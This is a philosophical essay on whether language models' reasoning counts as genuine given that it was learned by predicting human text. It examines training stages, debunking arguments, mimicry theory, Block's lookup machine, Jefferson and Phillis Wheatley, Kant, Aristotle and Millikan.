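# Is reasoning learned from human text only mimicry? The objection from origins to agency in language models

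## The objection, and how language models learn to reason

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and it produces text one piece at a time. Developers set the weights by training the network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use models of this kind. The leading companies now also train their models to write out their working before they answer. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, that the best models match or exceed people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming.

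Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether any of this is reasoning. One common ground for denying it is where the skill came from. The objection from origins is the claim that a model's reasoning is not genuine because the model learned it by predicting human text. People usually make the objection in a sentence ("it's only copying us"), which hides how much it assumes. Spelled out, it runs:

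1. A language model produces steps of reasoning because similar steps occur in text that people wrote.
2. Steps that a system produces for that reason are a copy of reasoning, not reasoning.
3. An agent must do its own reasoning.
4. So a language model is not an agent.

An agent here is something that acts and judges for reasons. The conclusion follows only if premise 1 covers all of the model's reasoning, since the argument would not apply to a model that did even some reasoning of its own. The argument also depends heavily on the word "because". A child carries the one in long addition because a teacher did, but few people would call the child's sum a copy of arithmetic. Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 2.

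### Who says something like this

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) come closest to the first two premises in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They discuss abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis that would explain an observation, such as inferring from a wet lawn that it rained in the night. They argue that when a model's output looks abductive, it does so because the model was trained on human texts that encode reasoning. They explain step-by-step working the same way. Adding "let's think step by step" to a question makes models more accurate on problems with several steps. On their account, the phrase triggers a style of output that resembles human working, which tends to accompany correct solutions in the training text. They also object that a model generates candidate explanations but has no feedback from the world with which to test them. Their claims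 cover only models that work by completing text, and their conclusion is about inference, not agency.

The best-known slogan, "stochastic parrots", comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, without any reference to meaning. Like the objection from origins, they infer from how a model is trained that it lacks something, but what they find missing is communicative intent. People who talk to each other share common ground, and each forms a picture of what the other believes and wants. The training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", so in their view the output cannot rest on any such picture, and any coherence a reader finds in it comes from the reader. Their test for real communicative intent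 is whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the output.

That argument is about meaning, and Millière and Buckner also read it that way. It's much less clear that it applies to long multiplication, where the skill is arguably just handling symbols by the right rules.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, does deny that language models are agents, and flatly. His reasons are different, though. Living things manufacture themselves, and so have a goal that nobody gave them, which is to stay alive. Their "software" and "hardware" are inseparable. They also live in what he calls a large world, where most problems arrive ill-defined, whereas an algorithm deals only with problems that someone has already made precise. An algorithm's goals, he argues, always come from outside. None of this depends on human text. Jaeger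 applies the point to anything that runs on an ordinary digital computer, whatever the training data, so a program that had never met a human sentence would fail his test as well. Reasoning isn't what he asks of an agent either: a bacterium that swims towards food passes. (His "mimicry" covers any imitation or simulation. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober use the word more narrowly, for resemblance explained by its effect on an audience that takes the copied feature as a sign of something further.)

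Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, accept premise 1 but reject premise 2. They agree that models learn to reason by imitating successful reasoners and then refining what they imitated. But they conclude that a simulation of reasoning can be a form of reasoning, though a brittle one that lacks common sense and grounding in the world. They also conclude that the term "stochastic parrot" no longer fits models that learn from their own output.

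The conclusion matters most to people who, in the tradition of Kant, ground moral standing in rational agency. They hold that a being has a claim to respect because it can weigh reasons and act on them. If the objection from origins succeeds, a language model has no such claim, however well it argues. Refuting the objection would remove one reason to deny the claim but would not establish it. Someone who grounds standing in the capacity to suffer can ignore the dispute, since a system might reason perfectly and feel nothing.

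### Three readings of the objection

The claim that the model's steps are "only a copy" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them without noticing.

The objection may be evidential, claiming that a model's origin removes our reason to infer reasoning from its behaviour. When a person works through a problem correctly, we take the working as a sign of reasoning, partly because we know of few other ways to produce it. We do know another way for a model, which has absorbed a vast number of worked problems in training. The model may still be reasoning, but its working is no longer evidence that it is. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of arguments of this form, which hold that a mental explanation is superfluous because facts about training already account for the behaviour. Behaviour that reasoning explains and copying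 does not would refute the objection on this reading, as would inspecting the network and finding that it carries out the inference.

On the stronger, constitutive reading, the right history is part of what it is to reason or act, so the wrong history rules it out. A perfect forgery, for example, is not a banknote because it didn't come from the mint, and examining the paper more closely won't change that. Grzankowski and colleagues take Bender and colleagues to argue roughly this way about understanding. On their interpretation, one can get coherent text by training a next-word predictor or by raising someone among speakers who must work out what others mean, but only the second history yields understanding. Refuting the constitutive reading would require a case that its defenders accept as reasoning despite a history they rule out, or a convincing account of reasoning in which history plays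 no part, so no test score could refute it.

The limit reading predicts that a system that learns by copying cannot do more than what it copied. A single system that learned only by copying and reliably solved problems beyond anything in its examples would refute it. How hard it is to refute depends on what "beyond" means. A model that learned algebra from one author and geometry from another might solve a problem that defeated both, and a defender of the limit reading could still call the result a recombination. The crudest version of the reading, that models only repeat memorised passages, is false, since Millière and Buckner point out that models demonstrably produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. They describe a better version, in which models succeed on problems that resemble their training examples closely enough and are unreliable on others. This would explain why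 a trivial change of wording sometimes sharply reduces their performance.

These readings can be true or false separately. A limit on what copying can achieve would not show that the copier does no reasoning, since a pupil who never gets past the textbook still reasons. And a defender of the constitutive reading could accept that a model surpasses every human author and still maintain that it only mimics reasoning.

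### What each stage of training rewards

Premise 1 is about causes, so whether it is true depends on the details of training. Training happens in stages, and the premise fits the early stages much better than the last one.

Developers begin with pretraining. The network takes in a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be a word or a fragment of one). The developers score it on the word that the author actually wrote:

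loss = −log p(actual next word)

They then adjust the weights slightly to make the loss smaller. The loss is 0 if the model gave the actual word a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Repeating this many times, over a collection that often runs to trillions of words, produces a base model, which is good at continuing text plausibly but bad at following instructions.

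Training a language model to predict text makes it more likely to produce whatever the author wrote, including mistakes. For example, suppose a model is given "17 × 24 =" and assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct product, 408, and 0.1 to 398, treating each product as a single word. If the author wrote 408, the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.51. If the author mistakenly wrote 398, the loss is 2.30, and the adjustment that follows makes the model more likely to predict 398 next time.

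The average loss doesn't depend on which answer is true either. Suppose that 95 in every 100 pages containing the multiplication give 408, the other five give 398, and nothing earlier on the page signals the error. The model minimises its average loss by matching those shares, assigning a probability of 0.95 to 408 and 0.05 to 398, for an average loss of 0.20. A model that assigned 0.999 to the correct product and 0.001 to the wrong one would have a higher average loss, 0.35.

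Pretraining can still reward arithmetic. Most authors multiply correctly, and a network cannot memorise every product, so one that can multiply will generally predict text better than one that can't. Grzankowski and colleagues argue more generally that predicting the next word across broad text involves a great many tasks, and that finishing "2 + 2 =" is one in arithmetic. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring, from the fact that developers pretrain a model to predict words, that predicting words is all it does.

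In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model with the same loss on a smaller, carefully chosen set of problems with detailed solutions that people wrote. A solution to 17 × 24 might read "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408." The loss applies to every word, so training rewards the model for these particular steps in this order. It gives little reward for another equally good route (17 × 25 = 425, 425 − 17 = 408), because the demonstrator didn't take it. If the demonstrator had written 17 × 4 = 58 and arrived at 398, training would teach the model that error.

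Many developers add a stage in which people rank the model's answers, as Kempt and Lavie describe. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. For 17 × 24, this rewards the working that raters prefer, which will mostly end in 408 if they check it. Raters who don't check can rank a tidy derivation of 398 above a messy derivation of 408.

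A developer can also train a model to copy another model's reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Writing a trace lets a model solve problems with many dependent steps that it could not solve in one pass. In a trace for our sum, 17 × 24, the model might start multiplying directly, give up, work out 17 × 25, subtract 17, and check the result. The loss is still minus the logarithm of the probability of each word, so training rewards the model for reproducing the false start as much as the check. Premise 1 is no longer literally true at this stage, since a machine wrote the text, but the worry behind it is, if anything, stronger, because the model now copies something that may itself be a copy. A convincing trace also doesn't prove much. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the trace had surprisingly little to do with whether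 the final answer was right, and in which models did better after training on traces that made no sense as algorithms.

Outcome training drops the model answer altogether. This is reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for one's own attempts) in which the model earns a reward only when its final answer or result passes a check. The model writes several attempts at 17 × 24, and a program compares each final answer with 408:

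reward = 1 if the final answer is 408, and 0 otherwise

The developers adjust the weights to raise the average reward, which here is the probability that an attempt ends in 408. In the simplest version, each adjustment makes every word of a successful attempt more likely, and failed attempts have no effect. Most versions in use also make the worse attempts less likely.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at 17 × 24. One goes through 340 + 68 and another through 425 − 17, and both end in 408. A third computes 340 + 58 and ends in 398. The fourth also writes 17 × 4 = 58 but still ends in 408. The third attempt gets no reward, though it may look as much like human working as the others. The fourth gets full reward despite its false step. Outcome training rewards only the final answer, 408, which is better than rewarding whatever people tend to write but isn't the same as rewarding good reasoning.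 It also depends on a correct answer key, which is one reason, as Kempt and Lavie note, that the method suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check the work definitively.

Outcome training partly answers the complaint by Floridi and colleagues about missing feedback, at least during training. It does not answer Jaeger, because an engineer chose the reward. Its effect on premise 1 is mixed. A model that never reaches 408 gets no reward and has nothing to learn from, so outcome training needs a model that already gets some answers right, and the steps in that model's early attempts come largely from human text. After outcome training, the model writes "340 + 68" partly because people wrote such things and partly because attempts that contained it ended in the right answer. The objection holds only if human text is the only cause that counts.

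## Does where a skill came from show that it is not real?

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of accepting or rejecting something because of where it came from, when its origin has no bearing on the question. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but benzene does have a ring, and chemists accept it because they tested the idea. Rejecting the ring because it came from a daydream would be an example of the fallacy. The objection from origins seems to reason the same way, since it judges a model's skill by how the model acquired it.

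Where a skill came from is often relevant to whether it is real, though. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor starts to wonder whether the student cheated or memorised the answers to reused questions. Suppose the tutor then finds the answer sheet in the student's bag. This fact concerns only where the answers came from, but the tutor would be foolish to ignore it.

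Some invented numbers make clear what the answer sheet does. Suppose the tutor starts out thinking it equally likely that the student can and can't do arithmetic, and the student gets full marks. Someone who can do arithmetic gets full marks 90% of the time, and someone who is guessing does so 0.1% of the time. By Bayes' rule:

P(can do arithmetic | full marks) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.999

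A student who has the answer sheet is about as likely to get full marks whether or not they can do arithmetic. Both likelihoods are now 0.9, so the probability that the student can do arithmetic drops back to 0.5. It doesn't drop further unless weak students are more likely to go looking for answer sheets. The sheet cancels the evidence from the test, but it isn't evidence that the student can't add. Full marks on a second test, with questions that weren't on the sheet, would bring the probability back up to 0.999.

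Read as a claim about evidence, the objection doesn't commit the genetic fallacy. It is only as strong as the claim that the model's training text contained something like the answers, and testing the model on problems whose answers the text didn't contain would address it. Someone who concludes that the model can't reason just because it was trained on such text does commit the fallacy, unless they can give a reason why reasoning must have a particular history.

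### Arguments that explain the mind away

Grzankowski and colleagues sort arguments of this general type in two ways. They separate arguments based on how developers trained the model from those based on how it works now. They also separate arguments that a mental explanation is superfluous, because another explanation already accounts for the behaviour, from arguments that it is ruled out, because the model fails some condition for having the mental state. The table gives their example of each combination.

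| | The mental explanation is superfluous | The mental explanation is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| **Appeal to training** | A model's reports of conscious experience are no sign of experience, because it learned from text that is full of such reports. | Coherent text is no sign of understanding, because only a history among speakers who model each other's intentions yields understanding. |
| **Appeal to mechanism** | A model's apparent assertions are no sign of belief, because successful next-word prediction fully explains them. | A model that avoids "pain" in a game feels none, because matrix multiplication involves no body and only embodied systems feel pain. |

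"It was only trained to predict the next word" belongs in the top left cell when people use it against the claim that language models reason. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, a superfluity argument works only if the debunking explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second. The debunking explanation must also be the better one.

The slogan has trouble with the competition test. "She passed the bar exam because she went to law school" doesn't compete with "she passed because she knows the law", since she learned the law there. Similarly, a model might produce correct inferences because developers trained it to predict text, and training might have done this by teaching it to infer. Some of the text it had to predict consists of inferences, such as "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal". Grzankowski and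 colleagues allow that a model may fail to learn logic from such examples, but the training objective doesn't imply that it must.

The version of the objection that appeals to mechanism ("it's just predicting the next word") has the same problem. We can explain a person's behaviour by their neurons or by their beliefs, and most people don't think they have to choose. Some philosophers do think that physical causes exclude mental ones, but that argument would rule out human reasoning as well as the machine's. Someone who uses it only against language models needs to explain why human reasoning is different.

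Explaining a model's behavior by its training does sometimes count against the model having the capacity it appears to have. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training on first-person descriptions of experience is plausibly a complete explanation of why a model describes experiences, and that this explanation competes with the model really having them. A network can predict the sentence "it hurts" from word patterns alone, without feeling pain. Arithmetic is different, because predicting the products of numbers the network has never seen multiplied requires some process that multiplies.

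On the second test, the debunking explanation, that the model "was trained to predict the next word", is usually defended as simpler because it doesn't posit any mental states. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that simplicity favours an explanation only when its rivals are otherwise equal, and this one is much less informative than its rival. They use the example of the Sally-Anne task, in which one character moves an object while another is away, and the subject has to say where the absent character will look for it. If a model passes because it can track what others believe, it should pass other tests of that ability. Its training to predict the next word would explain passing and failing equally well. They compare this to explaining human behaviour by matter in motion, which fits any behaviour after the fact but doesn't help predict it.

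A model's training is consistent with both superficial pattern matching and a general ability to solve a problem. A sceptic may answer that the training explanation predicts that the model will stumble when someone alters the problem slightly, but Grzankowski and colleagues attribute that prediction to the pattern-matching hypothesis.

They slightly understate how much the training explanation predicts. It does predict that a base model will repeat common human mistakes about as often as people make them. But this prediction about errors doesn't distinguish a system that multiplies and sometimes repeats a popular mistake from one that doesn't multiply at all.

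The debunker should therefore replace the slogan with a specific claim, such as "the model memorised this product". This competes with "the model multiplied", since each explains how the model got this particular answer. It is also informative, because it implies that the model will succeed on products that occur in the training text and fail on the rest. Memorisation may well be the better explanation for a famous exam question that thousands of websites reproduce, but each case needs its own evidence, which may favour the other explanation.

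Exclusion arguments need different treatment because they don't offer a rival explanation to compare. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that it is hard to establish either that a model fails the proposed condition or that the condition is necessary. On the first point, Bender and colleagues asserted that language models have no picture of the reader's state of mind, but developers now train models on a signal that estimates human preferences, which gives a model some reason to learn about what readers want. On the second, language models lack bodies, but cognitive scientists disagree about whether consciousness requires one. These difficulties put the burden of proof on whoever makes an exclusion argument, but they don't show that every such argument fails. A good theory of reasoning that required a certain history would meet the burden.

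Their positive view is also limited. They think people have some justification for crediting models with beliefs and desires in a minimal sense, on which a belief is an internal state with the right content and causal role. They say that states such as rational deliberation, moral agency and consciousness may demand much more. So someone could accept their whole case against debunking and still doubt that a language model is an agent.

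### What makes something a mimic

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, explain when a copy is a mimic as part of an argument about consciousness. They argue that if we met aliens who built spaceships and cooperated in complex ways, we should assume by default that the aliens were conscious, since it would be strange luck for humans to be among the few sophisticated beings in the universe that are. They argue that this default doesn't apply to mimics, and they count today's language models as mimics.

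On Schwitzgebel and Pober's account, mimicry needs three parties. The model (not a language model) is the thing copied, the mimic resembles it, and the receiver reacts to the resemblance. For example, predators that have learned to avoid the toxic monarch butterfly also avoid the viceroy butterfly, which looks like it. They label the monarch's wing pattern S1, the monarch's toxicity F, and the viceroy's wing pattern S2. S1 normally indicates F, and predators rely on this. The resemblance is mimicry because viceroys have S2 as a result of how predators respond to S1, not because viceroys are toxic.

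A mimic may actually have the feature it appears to have. The viceroy butterfly may be toxic to some predators, but it would still be a mimic as long as predators' reactions were the better explanation of its wing pattern. Mimicry also doesn't have to fool anyone, since a parrot's owner knows the parrot isn't a person. But copying alone isn't mimicry. If you cross a stream on the same stones as the person ahead to keep your feet dry, you are imitating them without mimicking them. You would be mimicking the members of a club if you held up three fingers, as they do, to get the doorkeeper to let you in.

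Schwitzgebel and Pober give an example in which a user asks ChatGPT for the capital of California and it answers that the capital is Sacramento. The people who wrote the training text are the model, ChatGPT is the mimic, and the user is the receiver. S1 is the human sentence about Sacramento, F is the writer's knowledge that Sacramento is the capital, and S2 is ChatGPT's sentence. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that S2 exists because it matches S1 and because the designers wanted text that users would interpret as meaningful. Pretraining reinforces only matches to human text. They say the answer would have changed if people had written something different about the same world, but not if the world had been different and the text the same. So we can't infer F from S2 without a further argument.

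They claim only that the usual sign of F is not evidence of F in the mimic's case, not that the mimic lacks F. They say the inference could be restored by a direct argument that F is present, or by an argument that nothing could produce S2 without F. They contrast the mimic with a child who learns a new word for an object, since the child's use of the word normally does come from knowing what it refers to.

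The account fits language models less neatly than butterflies. The pretraining loss doesn't refer to a receiver. A receiver comes in only because developers build the system for people to use, so whether an output is mimicry depends partly on what the developers wanted from the resemblance. A developer who wants a chatbot to sound sympathetic so that users feel understood is in the butterfly's position, while one who trains on worked solutions to get correct answers is closer to the person crossing the stream.

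The point about the world and the text is also less decisive than it looks. Most people who know that Sacramento is the capital of California have never been there and learned it from a teacher, a book or a map. If all those sources had been wrong in the same way, most of these people would be wrong too, but we still say they know the capital. A person can check the answer in ways that a model completing text can't, and this may be a real difference. But it affects what each can do about an error, and Schwitzgebel and Pober would need to explain why it matters when the answer is right.

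### From consciousness to reasoning

Schwitzgebel and Pober draw their conclusion about consciousness, and applying it to reasoning is a further step. In the extended argument, a correct solution written by a person (S1) normally indicates that the person worked the problem out (F), but a language model writes a similar solution (S2) because people wrote such solutions and users value them. A correct solution from a language model would therefore be no evidence that it worked anything out.

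This holds for problems whose answers are in the training text, but it breaks down on new ones, where it may be impossible to get S2 without F. For example, there are 90 million eight-digit numbers, and so about 4 × 10¹⁵ different pairs to multiply. Even a training text of 15 trillion words, with every word a different product, would cover fewer than one pair in 250. If a system reliably gives the right product for pairs picked at random, something must be working out the answers, because nearly all of them are missing from the text.

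Schwitzgebel and Pober allow for cases like this in their discussion of evolution. How much a mimic needs depends on how demanding the receiver is. A crude receiver accepts a toy that plays the word "hello", whereas a receiver who could detect every difference would be satisfied only by something that really had the mimicked feature. They also remark that, over evolutionary time, the obvious way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. No receiver is nearly that demanding about most mental traits, but anyone with a pocket calculator can detect a wrong answer to a multiplication problem.

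The argument from new problems depends on the problem being new in a sense that matters. Grzankowski and colleagues note that if a test changes only the names in a familiar story, a system can pass by copying the old answer, and they think nobody has a good theory of how much novelty is enough. Researchers test models on altered versions of known problems, with mixed results. Multiplication is an unusually clear case because we can count the possible problems. A new legal argument or proof may share most of its steps with old ones, and then we have to judge how much the system worked out for itself.

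The argument also shows only that something worked out the answer. The system might have used a method that no person would use, or called a calculator. Kempt and Lavie cite experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which a model did as well with meaningless filler as with its written steps. It failed when it had neither, so it evidently used the extra room for some computation that didn't depend on the meaning of the words. The mimicry argument is therefore still fairly strong when applied to the written steps. People write "wait, let me check that" when they catch a mistake, so the phrase alone is weak evidence that a model is checking anything. A correct answer to a new problem is much stronger evidence, though of computation rather than humanlike deliberation.

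Schwitzgebel and Pober concede that a language model is no longer a pure mimic if, after pretraining, developers reward it for correct answers or for reaching a goal, or attach tools such as maps and calculators, whose function isn't mimicry. Rewarding it for humanlike answers, however, makes it more of a mimic. Schwitzgebel and Pober still think that pretraining is the main reason current models produce text that resembles ours and that we can interpret. They say their argument will no longer apply if developers can someday train models primarily by engagement with the world, rewarding them for real communicative or practical success.

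A model's output can be mimicry in its wording but not in its result. Pretraining is clearly the best explanation of why a model writes English sentences in the style of a textbook, even if the model has also had a lot of outcome training, which rewards correct answers. But when the model correctly solves a problem whose answer appears nowhere in the training text, that reward may explain why the answer is correct better than the model's resemblance to human authors does.

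### Simulated storms and simulated sums

A defender of the objection can grant that a language model computes something and still call that computation a simulation of reasoning. The best-known version of this argument is the philosopher John Searle's 1984 remark, quoted by Schwitzgebel and Pober, that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to make us wet. On this view, a simulation of thinking is likewise not thinking.

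The standard reply is that a simulated calculation is a calculation. If a program simulates an abacus and the simulated beads end up showing 408, the program has multiplied 17 by 24. Multiplying means getting from two numbers to their product by steps that follow the rules, and an accurate simulation does that. A simulated storm, by contrast, cannot wet people because it contains no water. So whether simulated reasoning is real reasoning depends on whether reasoning is more like multiplication or a storm.

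The reply depends on what the model simulates. A film of someone doing long multiplication shows every step and ends with the right product, but the projector doesn't calculate. It would show the same digits whatever numbers one wanted to multiply. "Simulated reasoning" could mean a process with the structure of reasoning or text that looks like reasoning. The abacus argument applies to the first sense, and the stochastic parrot accusation is that models only produce the second. One can tell them apart by changing the inputs and checking whether the outputs change as they should.

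Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that this ability can be purely behavioural. They point out that people also use shortcuts they learned without grasping the principle behind them, and that much human understanding is knowing how to do something rather than being able to explain why it works. Felin and Holweg hold the opposing view that reasoning requires causal expectations about the world that go beyond any data. Kempt and Lavie accept that current models fall short of that, but reply that most people don't reason like Newton most of the time either, and that what the models do is a subset of human reasoning.

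This is a reasonable claim about the word "reasoning", but it won't persuade someone who holds the objection from origins. The definition includes the phrase "one's own intellectual capacity", and the dispute is about whether the capacity is the model's own or borrowed from the people who wrote its training text.

Treating reasoning as purely behavioural has a more basic problem. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table of sensible responses to every possible exchange. The machine would converse as well as an intelligent person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence because it only looks up replies. If he is right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

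Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, replies that nobody could build the lookup machine. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. So anything that exists and passes a sufficiently hard conversational test must be doing something other than looking up replies.

Gilestro extends the point to real language models. Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes. He estimates its training text at 4 to 15 terabytes, 30 to 100 times the size of the model, so the model can't be storing the text whole. It also can't be storing a table of the products of every pair of eight-digit numbers, which would take about 28,000 terabytes, some 200,000 times the model's size.

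He concludes from the size argument only that language models are not just huge tables. A model that can't store everything can still store a lot, and models demonstrably do, including the questions and answers of popular tests. Compression also doesn't amount to understanding, since an ordinary file-compression program shrinks text without comprehending it.

Block's imagined machine gives the objection from origins only limited support. The machine lacks intelligence because it looks up its answers, and it would lack intelligence whether a committee had written its table or the machine had come together by chance. If we opened a system and found that it carried out multiplication, it would still be multiplying rather than looking up answers, even if it had learned the method from human text. Block's example gives us a reason to examine a system's mechanism, and the system's history is a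 clue to what we may find there.

### Jefferson and Phillis Wheatley

Gilestro, a neurobiologist, believes that much scepticism about language models repeats an old mistake. The sceptic is committed to the view that a certain kind of being can't have a certain ability. When the being does what we normally take as evidence of the ability, the sceptic protects that view by redescribing the evidence as imitation, instinct or memorisation. His historical example is Phillis Wheatley, who was born in West Africa and reached Boston on a slave ship in 1761, at seven or eight years old. She was reading English fluently within sixteen months, and by her early teens she was writing polished verse in the classical style of the time. In 1772 Boston printers refused to publish her because they didn't believe that an African woman had written the poems. According to the literary scholar Henry Louis Gates,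 whom Gilestro follows, eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her and signed a statement that she was the author, which appeared at the front of her book the following year.

Thomas Jefferson wrote of Phillis Wheatley that religion had "produced a Phyllis Whately; but it could not produce a poet". Gilestro reads this as accepting the poems but denying that their author was a poet, and concludes that nothing Wheatley could have written would have changed Jefferson's mind. He sees the phrase "stochastic parrot" as a descendant of the remark. He also likens people who discounted Wheatley's poems because of her education to people who discount anything a model does because of its training data, although nobody discounts a mathematician's work because she went to school.

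The passage fits this reading only in part. In Query XIV of *Notes on the State of Virginia*, Jefferson calls Wheatley's poems "below the dignity of criticism" and ranks her beneath the bad writers whom Alexander Pope mocked in the *Dunciad*. He doesn't describe the poems as imitations. An earlier version of Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* made the parallel look closer by crediting Jefferson with calling Wheatley an "ape of genius", but the phrase doesn't occur in his passage on her, and the later version omits it. Jefferson also uses education in the opposite way, complaining that many black Americans had examples of fine work in front of them and, in his view, still produced nothing good.

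Other parts of Jefferson's passage are closer to the debate about language models. He grants black people a memory equal to that of whites but calls their reason "much inferior". People now draw roughly the same division when they accept that a language model remembers but deny that it reasons. Jefferson recalls that Roman slaves excelled in art and science, but sets the example aside because those slaves were white. He calls his conclusion "a suspicion only" and says that it needs many observations, but his treatment of the Roman example shows that he would dismiss observations that contradicted it.

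The comparison is a useful warning. If a sceptic lets the author's identity decide the verdict, no work by that author can change it, and the sceptic has stopped looking at evidence. It doesn't follow that sceptics about language models are doing this. Gilestro himself says that the parallel is only structural, that the wrongs done to enslaved people are not comparable to anything in this debate, and that his case against the sceptics rests on other arguments.

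The evidence also differs in an important way. Wheatley was a human being, and everything we know about human beings made it likely that she wrote poems the way other poets do. Jefferson had only his prejudice to set against that. We have no such background knowledge about a language model, and we do know that it absorbed a vast number of worked problems. That is much more like finding the answer sheet than noticing someone's race. Gilestro accepts that a model's history is real evidence. He imagines the same language model turning up on an alien probe, with no record of how it was built, and expects that many people would think it more likely to be intelligent than they do now. He doesn't call this inconsistent, but he thinks the important question is how much weight the history can still carry as evidence about behaviour and inner workings accumulates.

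He proposes a test of whether scepticism is honest. The sceptic must name in advance a result that would change their mind. Someone must actually be able to obtain that result, and it must also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. The evidential and limit readings of the objection pass, since a defender of either can name such a result.

The constitutive reading fails, since no performance would count, but this alone doesn't make it a prejudice. A bank isn't closed-minded when it rejects a perfect forgery, because everyone agrees about what makes a banknote genuine. There is no such agreement about reasoning, so the defender has to supply an argument. Gilestro leaves some room for one. His conclusions concern intelligence, which he defines as flexible success at reaching goals in varied and new environments, and he applies them mainly to systems with tools and memory,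 hardly at all to base models. One sceptical worry he counts as unresolved is that predicting human text yields a simulator of conversation and not an agent who converses. Another is that language and thought are subject to standards which a speaker can recognise as standards and revise, and that a model may conform to these without recognising them. Turning either worry into an objection from origins requires a theory of agency on which the missing thing can come only from the right kind of past.

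## Theories on which an agent's history matters

Some philosophers hold that a being's past is part of what makes it a thinker or an agent, and the constitutive reading is correct only if one of them is right. They disagree about what kind of past is required, so their theories may have different implications for a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and for the same model after outcome training.

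### Kant's plaster cast and Aristotle's grammarian

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A836/B864), Immanuel Kant describes a student who knows by heart every principle and proof in the system of Christian Wolff, the leading German philosopher of the previous generation. But if someone disputes one of Wolff's definitions, the student doesn't know where to find another. Kant calls him a "plaster cast" of a living person because he has modeled himself on someone else's reason.

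Kant faults the student for something the student can't do now. He thinks that learned material becomes a person's own rational knowledge only if it rests on principles from which the person could also criticise or even reject it. A student who began by memorising Wolff and later learned to argue with him would meet this condition.

A base model looks a lot like a copy of its sources. Pretraining rewards it for reproducing human writers' mistakes as often as they make them, and nothing in the loss encourages it to reject those mistakes. Outcome training does, at least on questions with known answers, because an attempt at 17 × 24 that ends in 398 instead of 408 gets no reward, however many writers made that mistake. Finding the faulty step is a separate skill, which a reward for the final answer encourages only indirectly.

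Kant makes an exception for mathematics. He thought that a pupil who learns it from a teacher still has rational knowledge of it, because teacher and pupil can get it only from reason. He seems to assume that the pupil follows the proofs, since one can memorise a proof as easily as a definition. If following the steps is enough, a skill can come entirely from a teacher and still belong to the pupil. So the passage gives the objection from origins the least support in arithmetic, where language models are easiest to test.

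Kant is harsher about imitation in ethics. "In morality there is no imitation", he wrote in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (4:409), and examples are useful only as encouragement. He argues that nobody can recognise an example as good without already having a standard to judge it by. Even the Jesus of the Gospels, he says, counts as holy only because we compare him with an ideal of perfection that reason supplies. This argument is about where the standard gets its authority, so it is compatible with children starting out by copying, but it counts against a base model, whose training text contains both kind and cruel acts. The text also contains many judgements about which acts are cruel, but pretraining rewards the model for predicting these judgements whether or not they are sound. Outcome training doesn't help much here, because it needs an answer that a program can check, and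 no program can check whether someone should have kept a promise.

Aristotle is less severe about copying. In *Nicomachean Ethics* II.4 he defends his claim that people become just by doing just acts. The objection is that anyone who does just acts must already be just, as anyone who writes grammatically must already be a grammarian. Aristotle answers that a person can write something grammatical by chance, or because someone told them what to write, while a grammarian does it from his own knowledge of grammar.

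Neither of these exceptions fits a base model that reliably multiplies numbers it has never seen together, because reliable success isn't chance and nobody is telling the model the answer. If it has a procedure for multiplying, the knowledge is in the model, whoever wrote the text it learned from. The exception for being told the answer does cover a model that repeats a memorised page. But Aristotle's point in the passage is that people acquire the knowledge by practising, often while a teacher tells them what to do. In Book VII he mentions beginners who can string together the phrases of a science but don't yet know it, because it has to become part of them and that takes time. They need more practice, and it doesn't matter that they started by repeating phrases.

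Aristotle sets stricter conditions for acting virtuously than for using grammar well. A just person must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a settled character. Outcome training may make a model's habits more settled, but it doesn't teach the model to choose sound reasoning steps for their own sake, because it rewards a false step that happens to lead to the right answer as much as a true one.

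Both philosophers distinguish copying from knowing by what a person can do now. The constitutive reading instead requires a theory on which two beings with the same abilities could differ because of their pasts.

### Functions that come from the past

Ruth Millikan gave the best-known theory of this kind in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Millikan's explanation is that hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, whereas the noise did nothing for the animals that made it. Roughly, a thing has the function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did F. The theory also explains malfunction, since a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping because of its ancestry.

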